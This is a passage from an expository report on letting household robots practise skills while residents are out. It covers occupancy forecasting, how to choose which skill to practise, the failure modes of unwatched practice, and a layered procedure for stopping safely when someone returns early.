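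The weekly probabilities are more balanced, but they produce many more dangerous errors. If somebody is away for half of the hours in question, the combined method in the last row would be wrong in a third of its "away" forecasts, since 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.68) = 1/3. A stricter threshold would reduce that share but leave the robot less time to practise. The weekly table also doesn't use information from earlier in the day, so it gives the same probability for eleven o'clock on a Tuesday whether the resident left at nine or is in bed with flu.

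### Matching today to past days

In *PreHeat*, Scott, Brush and colleagues made forecasts that do depend on the day so far. Their heating system divides each day into 96 quarter-hours and records whether anybody was home in each. To forecast at 10:30 a.m., it compares the 42 quarter-hours since midnight, plus the last four hours of the day before, with the same stretch of every past day. It picks the five days with the fewest differing quarter-hours and averages their occupancy records for later in the day. On a weekday it uses only past weekdays. If somebody was home at 1 p.m. on two of the five days, the forecast probability for 1 p.m. is 40%.

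The researchers ran the system from January to April 2011 in five family homes, three in Seattle and two in Cambridge, England, all belonging to project members or their colleagues. During waking hours, its forecasts for 90 minutes ahead were right 80% of the time in the median home. The families' programmed thermostat schedules were about ten percentage points less accurate. Forecasts for three hours ahead were only slightly less accurate than those for 90 minutes, which is encouraging for robots that need a whole morning to practise.

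High accuracy can be misleading. In the home with the highest accuracy, 86%, somebody was in for 89% of the day. When the house was empty, the system still predicted 93% of the time that somebody would be home, so a robot using those forecasts would hardly ever have practised.

PreHeat predicted an empty home whenever the probability of somebody being in was below one half, so it would have predicted one even if somebody had been home on two of the five matching days. A robot could require that nobody was home on any of the five, but five days are weak evidence that the home will stay empty. If somebody comes home on one such day in five on average, there will still be no return in five days about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

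When Scott and colleagues applied the method to one person's keys at a time, the median accuracy rose to 97%. However, the robot needs a forecast for the whole household, because the absence ends when the first resident returns.

More sophisticated analysis of the same kind of records probably won't improve the forecasts much. *Predicting household occupancy for smart heating control* (Kleiminger, Mattern and Santini, 2014) compared the leading methods on several months of records from 45 homes. The methods were right more than 80% of the time, close to the theoretical limit set by how regular the households were. Krumm and Brush cite research suggesting that only about 38% of a family's travel is routine.

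Better forecasts need more than a record of past absences. Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2002), in *Coordinate*, combined people's activity on several devices with the time, the day of the week and their calendars to forecast when they would be present and available. A calendar can show a one-off absence, such as a dentist's appointment, that past weeks would not predict, but people also cancel appointments without deleting them. Scott, Krumm and colleagues (2009), in *Home Heating Using GPS-Based Arrival Prediction*, trained an algorithm on location data to predict when an occupant would get home.

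### How waiting changes the odds

A household's past absences provide a more direct forecast. Let T be the length of an absence window in hours. The survival function S(t) is the share of absences that last longer than t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

If the home has already been empty for t hours, the chance that it stays empty for at least d more is

P(T > t + d | T > t) = P(T > t + d and T > t) / P(T > t) = S(t + d) / S(t)

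The last step works because every absence longer than t + d is also longer than t.

In an illustrative household, 90% of weekday absences last more than one hour, 82% more than three hours and 80% more than four. When the last resident leaves, the chance of three clear hours is 82%. If nobody has returned an hour later, the chance of three more clear hours is 0.80/0.90, or 89%. It rises because the 10% of absences that end within an hour, such as dog walks and trips to the bakery, have been ruled out.

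The table fills in the rest of this invented curve. For the evening, S(7) = 0.25, S(8) = 0.05 and S(9) = 0.01.

| Hours since the last person left | S(t) | Chance that the next hour is clear | Chance that the next three hours are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 98% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 93% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 99% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 91% | 6% |
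| 6 | 0.72 | 35% | 1% |

Waiting helps here only because short absences are common. If residents were equally likely to return at any moment, S(t) would be e^(−λt) for some rate λ. The ratio would be e^(−λd) however long the robot had waited, so the hour's wait would be wasted. Later in the day, waiting makes the odds worse. After four hours, the chance of three more clear hours drops to 31% because the residents' usual return time is approaching.

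The curve takes a long time to learn. The standard error of an estimated share is √(S(1 − S)/n), where S is the true share and n is the number of recorded absences. If the true share is 82%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 absences and about 9 with 20. A separate curve for Tuesdays would take 20 weeks to collect 20 absences. A new robot should therefore pool all weekdays at first and treat its forecasts cautiously.

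Detection errors can also make the curve too optimistic by lengthening the recorded absences. If the last resident leaves at nine and returns at noon, but the phone doesn't report the return and the system detects nobody until five, the system records a three-hour absence as eight hours. Records from the front-door contact could help catch such mistakes.

### Planning around people

Other researchers have planned robots' work around people who are at home. In *Please do not disturb!*, Tipaldi and Arras (2011) described a robot that learns a map of where and when people are active. Each place has a rate, λ, the expected number of human activities per hour, which changes over the day. They model these activities as a Poisson process, so if the rate is constant while the robot works somewhere for d hours, the chance that at least one activity occurs there is

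1 − e^(−λd)

For example, if a kitchen has two activities an hour at lunchtime and one every ten hours in mid-afternoon, a robot that cleans there for 20 minutes has a 49% chance of disturbing someone at lunchtime and a 3% chance in the afternoon. The planner has to route the robot through every room while keeping total interference low. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem in which the interference from each visit depends on when the robot arrives. In tests with simulated people following typical weekday routines, the planner disturbed fewer people, and for less time overall, than an ordinary route planner.

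*Planning Problems for Social Robots*, a companion paper, also uses the map for the opposite purpose, to find the route on which a robot is most likely to meet somebody before a deadline. A home robot could use such a route to decide which rooms to check first on its tour before practice.

Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2009), in *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner*, worked with whole routines instead of rates. Their planner takes several possible sequences of what a person will do next, each with a probability, and produces a robot plan that branches on what the sensors detect. The plan must also respect fixed constraints, such as the robot never being in the same room as the person. *Human-aware task planning* (2010), the journal version, gives the example of a resident who is expected to dress, have breakfast and go out. The robot should stay out of the bedroom while the resident is dressing,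 and clean the kitchen after breakfast.

Cirillo and colleagues describe one run in a real test apartment, where a person followed a morning routine from eight until one. The system had six possible routines and narrowed them to two. A robot vacuum then cleaned the rooms predicted to be free, choosing between two branches of its plan according to whether the person had finished relaxing in the living room. The robot completed every step, but a single demonstration with a cooperative resident can't establish an error rate.

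Branching plans would suit a practising robot, which could continue with plates if a resident's phone is still at the office at two and switch to towels if it isn't. The constraint would have to be stricter than keeping out of the resident's room, since some practice requires an empty home. The planner also assumes that actions take a fixed time and that the robot can't interrupt an action once it has begun. The plan can reduce encounters with residents, but the robot still has to be able to stop, because somebody who feels ill at work and comes home at eleven follows none of the routines on file.

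### Picking the skill that will help most

Kumar and colleagues call their rule for choosing what to practise Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate, after its three steps.

The robot starts with an optimistic estimate of its competence at a skill, a Beta(10, 1) distribution, to encourage it to try skills it knows little about. This is roughly equivalent to having already seen ten successes and one failure. In a simplified version with no learning between attempts, a robot that stands a plate correctly in 4 out of 10 attempts would estimate its competence as (10 + 4)/(11 + 10), or 67%. After 40 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate would be 45%, because the evidence outweighs the initial optimism. Since a real skill changes as the robot learns, Kumar and colleagues base the estimate on a sliding window of attempts. A more elaborate statistical method did no better in their preliminary tests.

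The robot estimates how its competence at each skill changes with the number of attempts it has learned from, and extrapolates to predict its competence after one more attempt. If practice has stopped helping, the predicted gain is about zero. The method assumes that practice never makes a skill worse.

To work out how much that gain would help, the robot puts the predicted competence into its plans for the tasks people have given it so far and recalculates how often those plans would succeed. The planner gives each skill a weight of −log *c*, where *c* is its competence. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the competences, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to work.

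In a hypothetical household, 70% of requests are to load plates and 30% are to fold towels. To load a plate, the robot must open the door (95%), pull out the rack (90%) and grasp the plate (90%) before standing it in a slot. To fold a towel, it must first pick it up (95%).

| Skill | Competence now | Predicted after more practice | Gain in overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing a plate in a slot | 50% | 53% | 1.6 points |
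| Folding a towel | 70% | 74% | 1.1 points |
| Placing a champagne flute, which nobody asks for | 20% | 30% | 0 |
| Using a slot with a bent prong | 5% | 5% | 0 |

For plates, the gain is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.03, or about 1.6 percentage points. The robot therefore practises plates rather than the bent prong (its weakest skill) or the flute (the skill that would improve most).

The rule for choosing what to practise consistently needed less practice than seven alternatives to reach a given success rate, in tests across three simulated environments with ten runs per method. One environment was a corridor of 25 rooms with a light switch at the far end. The robot had a "jump" skill that always failed, and the alternative that focused on failures kept practising it.

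The trials on the real Spot robot tested only the paper's own method because each one took so much time. They show that a robot can improve through this kind of practice, but the evidence that this rule beats simpler ones comes from simulation. Progress was also uneven. Halfway through practice on the ball-and-ring task, average success was 20%, and three of the five trials were still at zero. In the toy-clearing task, one trial went from solving all three test tasks to solving two in the second half of its practice. A household could easily see no improvement after the first afternoon of noisy practice, so its robot shouldn't drop a skill after one disappointing session.

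The method also depends on a lot of preparation. Kumar and colleagues gave the robot a list of skills, a test of success for each, object detectors and a reasonable range of settings to try. A robot controlled by one large neural network may have no such list, so its maker would have to define the skills and tests separately. The method assumes that people's requests stay much the same over time. A big family dinner may change those requests, so it would be better to let residents tell the robot beforehand what to practise.

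### Fitting practice into the absence

Kumar and colleagues' rule doesn't account for how long an attempt takes or whether somebody might walk in during it. If a plate attempt takes six minutes, including the reset, and a towel takes three, the robot gains 0.27 points a minute on plates and 0.38 on towels. On that measure alone, it would practise only towels. But it can put down a towel almost at once, so a sensible schedule uses the hours when somebody may return for towels and the hours when the home is likely to stay empty for plates.

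The forecast and the choice of skill fit together in six steps:

1. Forecast. Use the survival function to estimate how likely each coming hour is to stay clear, and shorten the window if a calendar or a phone's location points to an earlier return.
2. Reserve. Set aside time at the end to restore the room before somebody is likely to return.
3. Rank. Work out how much each skill should gain per minute, counting set-up and reset.
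4. Place the practice that is hard to stop. Put it at the start of a reliable stretch, so that if it overruns, it does so while a return is still unlikely.
5. Fill the uncertain time with practice that the robot can abandon within seconds.
6. Revise. Update the forecast after every attempt, and begin another only if there is time to finish it.

In this example, the last resident of the household in the survival table leaves at 9:30 on a Tuesday. The resident has tapped to confirm that nobody is home. The robot practises with plates only when the home is at least 97% likely to stay empty for the next hour, and with towels when it is at least 90% likely. A maker would have to set these limits according to how safely the robot stops. The robot also checks the rooms before each session with plates.

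| Time | Activity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30–9:45 | Waits on its dock | Somebody may have forgotten something |
| 9:45–10:30 | Folds towels, 15 attempts | The first hour has only a 90% chance of staying clear |
| 10:30–11:30 | Tours the home, makes 8 attempts with plates, puts the plates away | 98% chance of a clear hour |
| 11:30–12:30 | Folds towels, 20 attempts | Somebody may come home for lunch |
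| 12:30–2:00 | Tours the home, makes 13 attempts with plates, puts the plates away | 97% chance that the whole period is clear |
| 2:00–3:10 | Folds towels, 23 attempts | Returns become more likely towards the end |
| 3:10–3:30 | Restores the room and returns to its dock | After 3:30, the next hour has only a 35% chance of staying clear |

The schedule can change at any time. One resident works 40 minutes' drive away and the other only ten, so the drive-time rule never guarantees more than ten minutes. Suppose the nearer resident sets off for home at 1:06 and the robot learns this at 1:07, two minutes into an attempt with a plate. The robot finishes the attempt at 1:11 and needs five minutes to put the plates away, so it is done at 1:16, the earliest the resident could arrive. If the resident's phone is flat, the robot gets no warning until the front door opens.

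On this curve, there is a 28% chance each day that somebody comes home before the robot has docked. The chance that they arrive during a session with plates is only about 4.5%, because the schedule avoids the first hour and lunchtime. Over 200 practice days a year, that would still happen about nine times.

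## What can go wrong when the robot practises unwatched

Under the schedule above, the robot practises alone from half past nine until half past three. Robots have practised for longer in experiments, but mostly in rooms that researchers had prepared, and often with somebody stepping in about once an hour.

### How long robots have practised without help

Zhu and colleagues came closest to leaving a robot entirely alone. They left a physical three-fingered hand to practise turning a valve and sliding beads along a rod, without anyone resetting anything. It learned one skill in about 5 hours and the other in about 17, though the paper is inconsistent about which was which. Mistakes in these tasks were easy to recover from, since a bead on a rod can't roll out of reach.

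Harder tasks needed more human help. *Demonstration-Bootstrapped Autonomous Practicing via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that practised on a kitchen unit with a sliding door, a cabinet door and a stove knob. Each had two positions, and the arm practised moving between the eight possible arrangements. The tasks reset one another, so opening the cabinet set up practice at closing it. If an attempt left the door half open, the robot carried on from there. A person still reset the unit after every 50 attempts, about once an hour. People had also spent two and a half hours demonstrating the movements beforehand, and without those demonstrations the robot never succeeded.

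In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) taught an arm to do and undo each task, from 50 demonstrations in each direction. To practise hanging a cloth on a hook, for example, the arm also had to learn to take the cloth off and drop it. The researchers reset the scene about once an hour on average, though they sometimes left the robot alone for several hours.

Two other teams let robots move around. In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL* (Mendonca, Panov and colleagues, 2024), Spot robots practised moving chairs, standing up a dustpan and sweeping a paper bag inside a railed pen. During sweeping practice, a second robot picked up the bag and dropped it back at the start. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), a small wheeled robot learned to cross a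 room furnished like a living room and, in a separate test, an arm learned to push a bowl. People online judged both robots' progress.

| Study | Robot and place | Practice | Help during practice | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Robot hand, laboratory | About 5 and 17 hours | None | Beads: 10% with random movement, over 80% after about 20 hours |
| Gupta and colleagues | Arm, purpose-built kitchen unit | Over 25 hours | Reset about once an hour | 83%, then 95% |
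| Sharma and colleagues | Arm, laboratory | 10–30 hours per task | Reset about once an hour on average | Cloth on hook: 26%, then 62%. Peg in hole: 4%, then 52% |
| Balsells and colleagues | Wheeled robot, home-like room | 8 hours | 453 remote judgements | Improved (shown as a curve) |
| Same study | Arm, small arena | 1 hour | 200 remote judgements and a nudge about every 30 minutes | Improved (shown as a curve) |
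| Mendonca and colleagues | Spot robots, railed pen of about 6 × 5 metres | 8–15 hours per run | Minimal, by the paper's description | About 21% on average with hand-written controllers, 80% with practice |

Gupta and colleagues measured the same system before and after practice, but the "before" figures from Sharma and colleagues come from a system that only imitated the demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues compared the best saved version of that system with the best saved version of the one that practised.

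None of these robots practised in a home where people lived. Gupta and colleagues reset theirs on a schedule, and Sharma and colleagues did so partly to add variety, so an hourly reset doesn't mean the robot got stuck every hour. Still, it's unclear how well these robots would have learned without the resets, and a robot alone for six hours would miss about six of them. In simulation, Gupta and colleagues increased the gap between resets from 10 attempts to 20 without a significant loss, but they expect longer gaps to hurt.

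More recent work has relied on people more openly. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. The robot learned from its own attempts, but people labelled each one a success or failure, and expert operators took over during some attempts to correct mistakes. On the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

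The trained robot then made espresso for 13 hours straight, and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. It had already finished learning, so these runs show that a skilled robot can work alone for an afternoon, but not that it can learn the skill alone. Researchers are still working to make real-world training of such models more efficient, as in *VLA-Precision* (2026), and to reduce the human effort involved, as in *HELP* (2026).

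### Stuck robots, lost objects and worse

Getting stuck is the mildest failure. In Balsells and colleagues' experiments, the bowl the arm was pushing got stuck in corners. Sharma and colleagues' robot could stay in one situation because it explored poorly, even though it was physically able to leave. A home robot that gets stuck at ten in the morning loses the rest of the day's practice, and if it is holding the fridge door open, the food may spoil.

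A dropped object can also end a session. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a kettle that falls off the table and out of a fixed arm's reach. A humanoid could bend down and pick it up, so it would lose fewer objects this way, but it can also reach far more of the household's belongings.

Roboticists call a state irreversible if no action by the robot leads back to where it started. This definition is about whether practice can continue, so it's a poor measure of harm. A plastic plate that falls behind the dishwasher is irreversible for most robots but does little harm. Scratching a table or frightening a cat can count as reversible because the robot can still practise afterwards.

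Spills and fires can grow all day in an empty home. For example, if a robot knocks a tap on at 10 a.m. and a plate blocks the drain, a flow of 6 litres a minute will put 2,880 litres of water through the kitchen by 6 p.m.

Practice can make a fire more likely. In four of Gupta and colleagues' eight arrangements, the stove knob is turned. Their software is designed to spend equal time on all eight, which is harmless in a purpose-built unit. On a working stove, the same rule would leave a burner on for about half the practice time. Learning from mistakes wouldn't prevent this, because the robot would be following its software correctly, so the maker has to exclude such goals beforehand.

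None of these experiments tested practice around pets. A robot may practise moving a chair while a cat is asleep on it. The cat may also jump onto the counter during an attempt, while the robot is looking at the plate. If a robot as heavy as NEO fell on it, the cat could lie injured until a resident came home.

### When the robot rewards itself for a mistake

A robot that scores its own attempts can spend hours learning the wrong thing. Suppose that in the camera image, a plate leaning against the outside of the rack looks like one standing in a slot. The robot rewards itself and becomes more likely to lean the next plate there too.

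Even a small error rate in the robot's success checker can make many rewards wrong early on, when most attempts fail. In an invented example, the robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the checker recognises 95% of the successes but also passes 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 95 successes and 45 failures, so about a third of the rewards are wrong. That share can then grow, because the robot learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, including the failures that pass the check.

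Vision systems sometimes detect the wrong objects or mislabel them. Mendonca and colleagues' detector kept picking out chairs beyond the railings of the robot's pen, so they discarded anything it found outside. It also labelled a crumpled paper bag inconsistently, so they searched for "poster", "clipboard" and "street sign" as well as "bag".

Correct scores can mislead too. When Zhu and colleagues' simulated hand practised without resets, it scored well during training but did badly in tests from other starting positions. A robot may therefore succeed in 90% of an afternoon's attempts only because it kept starting from an easy position. It should set aside some attempts as tests, start them from varied positions and check the results in a second way, such as pulling the rack out to see whether the plate stays up.

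### Learning to undo each attempt

One remedy is to let the robot try only what it can undo. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return everything to the start. The second policy also acts as a check on the first. Before the robot takes an action *a* in a state *s*, the software estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards, and allows the action only if

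Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. Suppose the robot is holding a plate over the rack, and Q_min is 0.9. Lowering the plate slowly scores 0.97, so the software allows it. Dropping it from ten centimetres scores 0.6, so the software blocks that action and the reset policy takes over. As the robot gets better at resetting, more actions pass the test.

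In a simple simulated grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. When a simulated arm learned to push a puck, the method reached the same final performance as ordinary training with half as many manual resets.

The method has a serious weakness when used in a kitchen. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. A home robot would have to break some glasses before it learned not to. The maker could let robots break them in a laboratory instead, but a household's kitchen may contain hazards the laboratory didn't have.

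The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether somebody has to retrieve a block or sweep up a broken wine glass. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each kind its own penalty. Even then, the threshold limits the risk but doesn't remove it. If it allows a 1% chance per attempt that the robot can't undo the result, the robot could have two or three such accidents in 240 attempts, the number of skill executions Spot needed to learn the ball-and-ring task.

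### Predicting trouble and asking for help

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained a classifier to recognise irreversible states. The robot receives a low reward for entering these states, so it learns to avoid them. If the classifier estimates a less than 50% chance that the current state is reversible, the robot asks a person to step in.

The classifier learns from labels that people provide, and Xie and colleagues found a way to collect them with few questions. Once the robot enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible, so a person only has to find the moment when that happened. They can check the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about log₂T questions for a recording of T steps, so a resident could label 10,000 steps by answering only 14 questions.

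In simulation, the robot needed 80 interventions while training to place a mug and 124 while training to insert a peg, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Interventions became rarer as training went on. Sharma and colleagues' real arm recorded about 3.5 steps a second. At that speed, 25,000 steps would take about two hours, and the 3 million steps of training would take about ten days without a break. A robot that needed help at the same rate would call for it two or three times during a six-hour absence.

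Labelling is a further burden, with about 1,000 labels needed for the mug task and about 2,000 for the peg task. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may fail to recognise them and greatly delay the next call for help. In a home, the first spill of the year would be such a state.

In a simulated maze, the robot learned better if it moved at random after judging itself stuck, because this gave the classifier more varied examples of irreversible states. This part of the method would be dangerous at home, where a robot standing among broken glass, for example, should keep still.

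Asking for help also works only if somebody can give it. A resident at work can do little for a stuck robot, so the robot needs a safe way to wait, possibly for hours.

### Limits that don't have to be learned

A maker can prevent many accidents by limiting the robot's speed and force. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so capping NEO's hand at 0.25 metres per second instead of its maximum of 8 would cut that energy by a factor of about 1,000. A force limit would make the robot stop before it bends a jammed rack. The safety standards in the next section cover such limits in more detail.

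Slow movement doesn't help once the robot has dropped something. A glass that falls from a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor at about 4.2 metres per second, however slowly the arm was moving. Slow practice may also fail to teach the timing that a skill needs at normal speed.

A list of permitted objects is more useful for protecting breakable things. The robot could practise with plastic plates and ordinary towels, and avoid glass, knives, medicines and anything hot. The household could turn off the water to the dishwasher and switch off the stove at the wall, so that a mistake with a tap or knob would do less damage. These precautions can still fail if the robot misidentifies an object or knocks something over while reaching for a permitted one.

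Limiting where the robot can go also helps. Mendonca and colleagues walked Spot around the pen to make a map before practice began, and the robot used the map to avoid collisions. When it moved freely without their procedures for approaching and grasping objects, its arm could jam in the railings or hit the wall. It also made no meaningful progress, so the restrictions helped it learn as well as keeping it safe. At home, practising in one closed room would keep pets out and contain the mess. But closing the kitchen would stop a cat from reaching food kept there, and moving a chair would make the map out of date.

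A remote supervisor could deal with the remaining problems. They could stop the robot, judge whether a plate was broken, and guide the arms out of a tangle, but they couldn't mop the floor if the robot had fallen over. If each robot needed five minutes of help an hour, six robots would take up half of one person's time, and calls would sometimes overlap.

### What the robot doesn't learn when nobody is there

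When nobody is home, there is also nobody to correct the robot. In Amin and colleagues' method, an operator who sees an attempt going wrong takes over, and the training treats the operator's movements as good examples. This shows the robot how to recover, which a score of zero at the end of the attempt doesn't do. But Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the attempt, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

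People also decide what counts as success. In one of Amin and colleagues' tests, a folded T-shirt counted only if the collar faced up. A robot practising alone could fold every shirt neatly with the collar facing down and score each one as a success, whereas a resident would have objected to the first. People have many household preferences like this, which they often don't think to mention until they see them broken.

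Balsells and colleagues' system, called GEAR, collects some human judgement without anyone being in the room. It shows a remote worker two moments from the robot's practice and asks which is closer to the goal. The worker can also answer that they can't tell. The software then estimates a distance *d* from each state to the goal *g*, using the rule

P(worker picks s₁) = e^(−d(s₁,g)) / (e^(−d(s₁,g)) + e^(−d(s₂,g)))

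If the estimated distances are 1 and 2, the rule predicts that workers will pick the first state 73% of the time. Training adjusts the distances until the predictions fit the workers' answers. The robot then heads for an intermediate state that seems close to the goal and, based on its past experience, reachable.

The robot can practise something else until the answers arrive. In simulation, it needed fewer answers in total when people gave them less often, but it took longer to learn. Feedback is cheap, since workers received 50 cents for answering a set of 12 questions.

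Balsells and colleagues point out that each answer carries very little information. A comparison between two pictures can't show that the robot was too loud, or that it scraped a good bowl on the way. Remote workers can tell which plate is closer to the rack, but they don't know that this family keeps the bottom left corner free for pans. The method also doesn't guarantee safety, because an answer that arrives an hour later can't prevent an accident.

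Residents could answer similar questions themselves in the evening, for example by saying which of two finished racks, or two recordings with sound, they prefer. This would teach the robot more about the household than strangers can. But residents would see only what the robot selected, so they couldn't react to things no designer thought to ask about, as someone in the kitchen would.

### A skill perfected in an empty room

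Practice improves a skill mainly in the conditions where it takes place. Sharma and colleagues showed this in a cube-grasping test. A robot that imitated demonstrations from a narrow range of starting positions succeeded 85% of the time in that range and 8% outside it. After practising from varied positions, it succeeded 82% of the time outside the original range.

An empty home provides some of this variety, because the light changes through the day and plates end up in different places. But the robot doesn't get to practise with a child reaching into the rack, someone standing beside the open door, or someone taking the plate away halfway through. A 95% success rate after a month of weekday practice applies to an empty kitchen, and the rate at breakfast time could be much lower. None of the experiments in the table measured that difference.

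Practice could make a robot more dangerous around people. Amin and colleagues' scoring subtracts a point for every step before the task is complete, so a quick success scores higher than a slow one. A robot practising with this kind of score in an empty kitchen might discover that swinging the plate in a wide arc saves a second. Because nobody is standing next to the dishwasher, the movement doesn't lower its score, and the robot may repeat it when somebody is there.

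A maker can reduce this risk by keeping the software that avoids people separate from the skill and letting that software override the skill at all times. During practice, the robot could also treat the places where people usually stand as occupied. It would still need to try each new skill slowly with a resident watching before using it in everyday life. The robot's reports should give separate success rates for when it practises alone and when it uses the skill around people.

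### Practising while residents are at home

If the robot needs resets, corrections and a final test around people, it could practise while residents are at home. This proposal is strongest when somebody is in or near the kitchen, the robot moves slowly with safe objects, and the resident can stop it at any time. The resident can then free a stuck bowl in a few seconds or mop up after an overflowing sink with a towel. If the robot handles a collar wrongly, it finds out on the first shirt, and it doesn't develop habits that work only in an empty room.

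Supervised practice removes the need to prove that the home is empty, as long as every attempt is gentle enough to be safe with people there. Attempts that gentle would also protect a household cat.

The main drawback is the time it takes from people. Sharma and colleagues' tasks took 10 to 30 hours each, so a single skill could take a month at an hour an evening. Few people would watch closely for that long, and most would tire of the noise. Being in the house is much less work than watching, though. If the robot needs a two-minute reset once an hour, 20 hours of practice takes only 40 minutes of a resident's effort. Amin and colleagues found that even one round of attempts and corrections often improved a skill significantly, so a robot with a good pretrained model may need less practice.

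Supervised practice is also risky, because it puts people close to a robot that is bound to make mistakes, and a resident who is cooking may not react in time. Forceful practice therefore belongs in the maker's laboratory rather than in a home, whether or not anyone is in.

The two approaches can be combined. The robot could learn a skill with somebody at home, and practise it alone only after enough attempts without a rescue. A few attempts may be enough for towels, but plates need many more. By a common statistical rule, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 100 attempts without a rescue, the robot might still need help 3% of the time. The schedule in the previous section has 21 attempts with plates a day, so the chance of needing at least one rescue on a given day could be as high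 as 1 − 0.97²¹, or 47%.

To bring that daily chance below 5%, the robot would need about 1,230 attempts in a row without a rescue. At six minutes each, that is 123 hours of practice with somebody at home, and the count should start again if learning substantially changes the skill. No household will do this for every skill, so the evidence would have to come from the maker's test kitchens or be pooled from many homes. Until a maker has that evidence, the robot should practise with plates only when somebody is home.

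## Stopping safely when somebody comes home early

On 28% of practice days in the invented schedule used earlier, somebody comes home before the robot has docked. Early returns are therefore routine, and the robot needs a way to stop safely whether it has a minute's notice or none.

### How much warning a phone gives

Suppose a resident crosses a geofence of radius R and heads straight home at speed v, and the alert reaches the robot after a delay D. The robot's warning time is

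W = R / v − D

With a detection radius of 150 metres, somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 107 seconds to reach the house. If the alert takes 60 seconds to reach the robot, the robot has about 47 seconds to stop. A driver at 10 metres per second covers the same distance in 15 seconds, so the alert arrives 45 seconds after the driver does.

In the table, a negative number means that the resident arrives before the alert.

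| How the resident travels | 150 m fence, 60 s delay | 150 m fence, 180 s delay | 1,000 m fence, 60 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.4 m/s | 47 s | −73 s | 654 s |
| Cycling, 5 m/s | −30 s | −150 s | 140 s |
| Driving, 10 m/s | −45 s | −165 s | 40 s |

Delays of 180 seconds are realistic on Android phones that restrict background apps. The actual warning time will often be somewhat longer, because streets rarely run straight to the door and drivers also have to park and find their keys.

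If the robot needs s seconds to stop, the fence needs a radius of v × (D + s), where v is the resident's speed and D is the detection delay. For a resident driving at 10 metres per second and a 60-second delay, a 15-second stop requires 750 metres, and five minutes of putting plates away requires 3.6 kilometres. The larger radius would count residents as home while they were at the local supermarket, and the robot would lose much of its practice time.

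No radius helps if the phone never reports the crossing, which happened on almost a third of the days in the Konstanz students' test. Residents can also give warning themselves by manually switching the household to "Home" in Google's Home app when they leave the office. But someone who leaves work feeling ill may not think to do this.

### Door sensors and the robot's own senses

A contact sensor on the front door detects people whose phones give no warning, but it leaves the robot very little time to stop. If the kitchen is five metres from the door, somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second gets there in about three seconds.

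Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe a Siemens test in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a one-inch cube between workstations. A light curtain, a set of beams that detect anything crossing them, guarded the open side of the work area. Detecting an intrusion and sending the stop command took about a tenth of a second, and the robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. If the wireless link used its full time-out of 192 milliseconds, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

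Factories use the stopping time to decide how far a sensor must be from a machine:

S = K × T + C

Here K is a person's approach speed, set at 1.6 metres per second for walking, and T is the total stopping time. C allows for how far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them. With a stopping time of 1.1 seconds, K × T is about 1.8 metres. A sensor on the kitchen door would have to be at least that far from anything the robot could reach, and farther if the robot might be walking towards the door. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 3.3 metres before the robot stopped.

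A robot takes longer to set down a plate than to stop moving. If setting it down takes eight seconds, somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers nearly 13 metres in that time, which is longer than most hallways. The robot should therefore practise only movements that it can freeze partway through without hurting anyone. When somebody comes home, it should freeze first and put the plate down afterwards.

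Door contacts can also miss people who come in through a garden door without a sensor or who were upstairs all along. A closing door is ambiguous. Carter and colleagues describe a smart lock that unlocks for a resident, detects the door opening and closing, and wrongly records the resident as inside when they stayed on the step. A robot could make the opposite mistake and treat the closing door as a departure.

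The robot's own cameras and microphones therefore have to back up the phone and the door. They should cover the doorway behind the robot as well as the rack in front of it. Any one of these signals should stop practice, as should losing the connection to the sensors. Ding and colleagues cut the G1's connection in four different ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. However, with only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be more than 20%.

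### The stop, layer by layer

A stop should make the robot less dangerous at every stage, in case the person arrives before it has finished:

1. Slow down. The robot reduces its speed at once and starts no new attempt.
2. Deal with what it is holding. It puts a plate on the nearest clear surface, or holds it still if there is none within reach. Letting go is right for a towel, or when the hand has caught somebody's sleeve.
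3. Retract. It draws its arms in towards its body and away from the rack, where fingers could get trapped.
4. Switch off heat or water. If a tap is running or a burner is on, this moves up to second place, because the danger grows while the robot does other things.
5. Move clear of the entrance. It leaves the person a free path in and out, and stays put if they are already close.
6. Announce itself. It says aloud that it is a household robot and that it is stopping.

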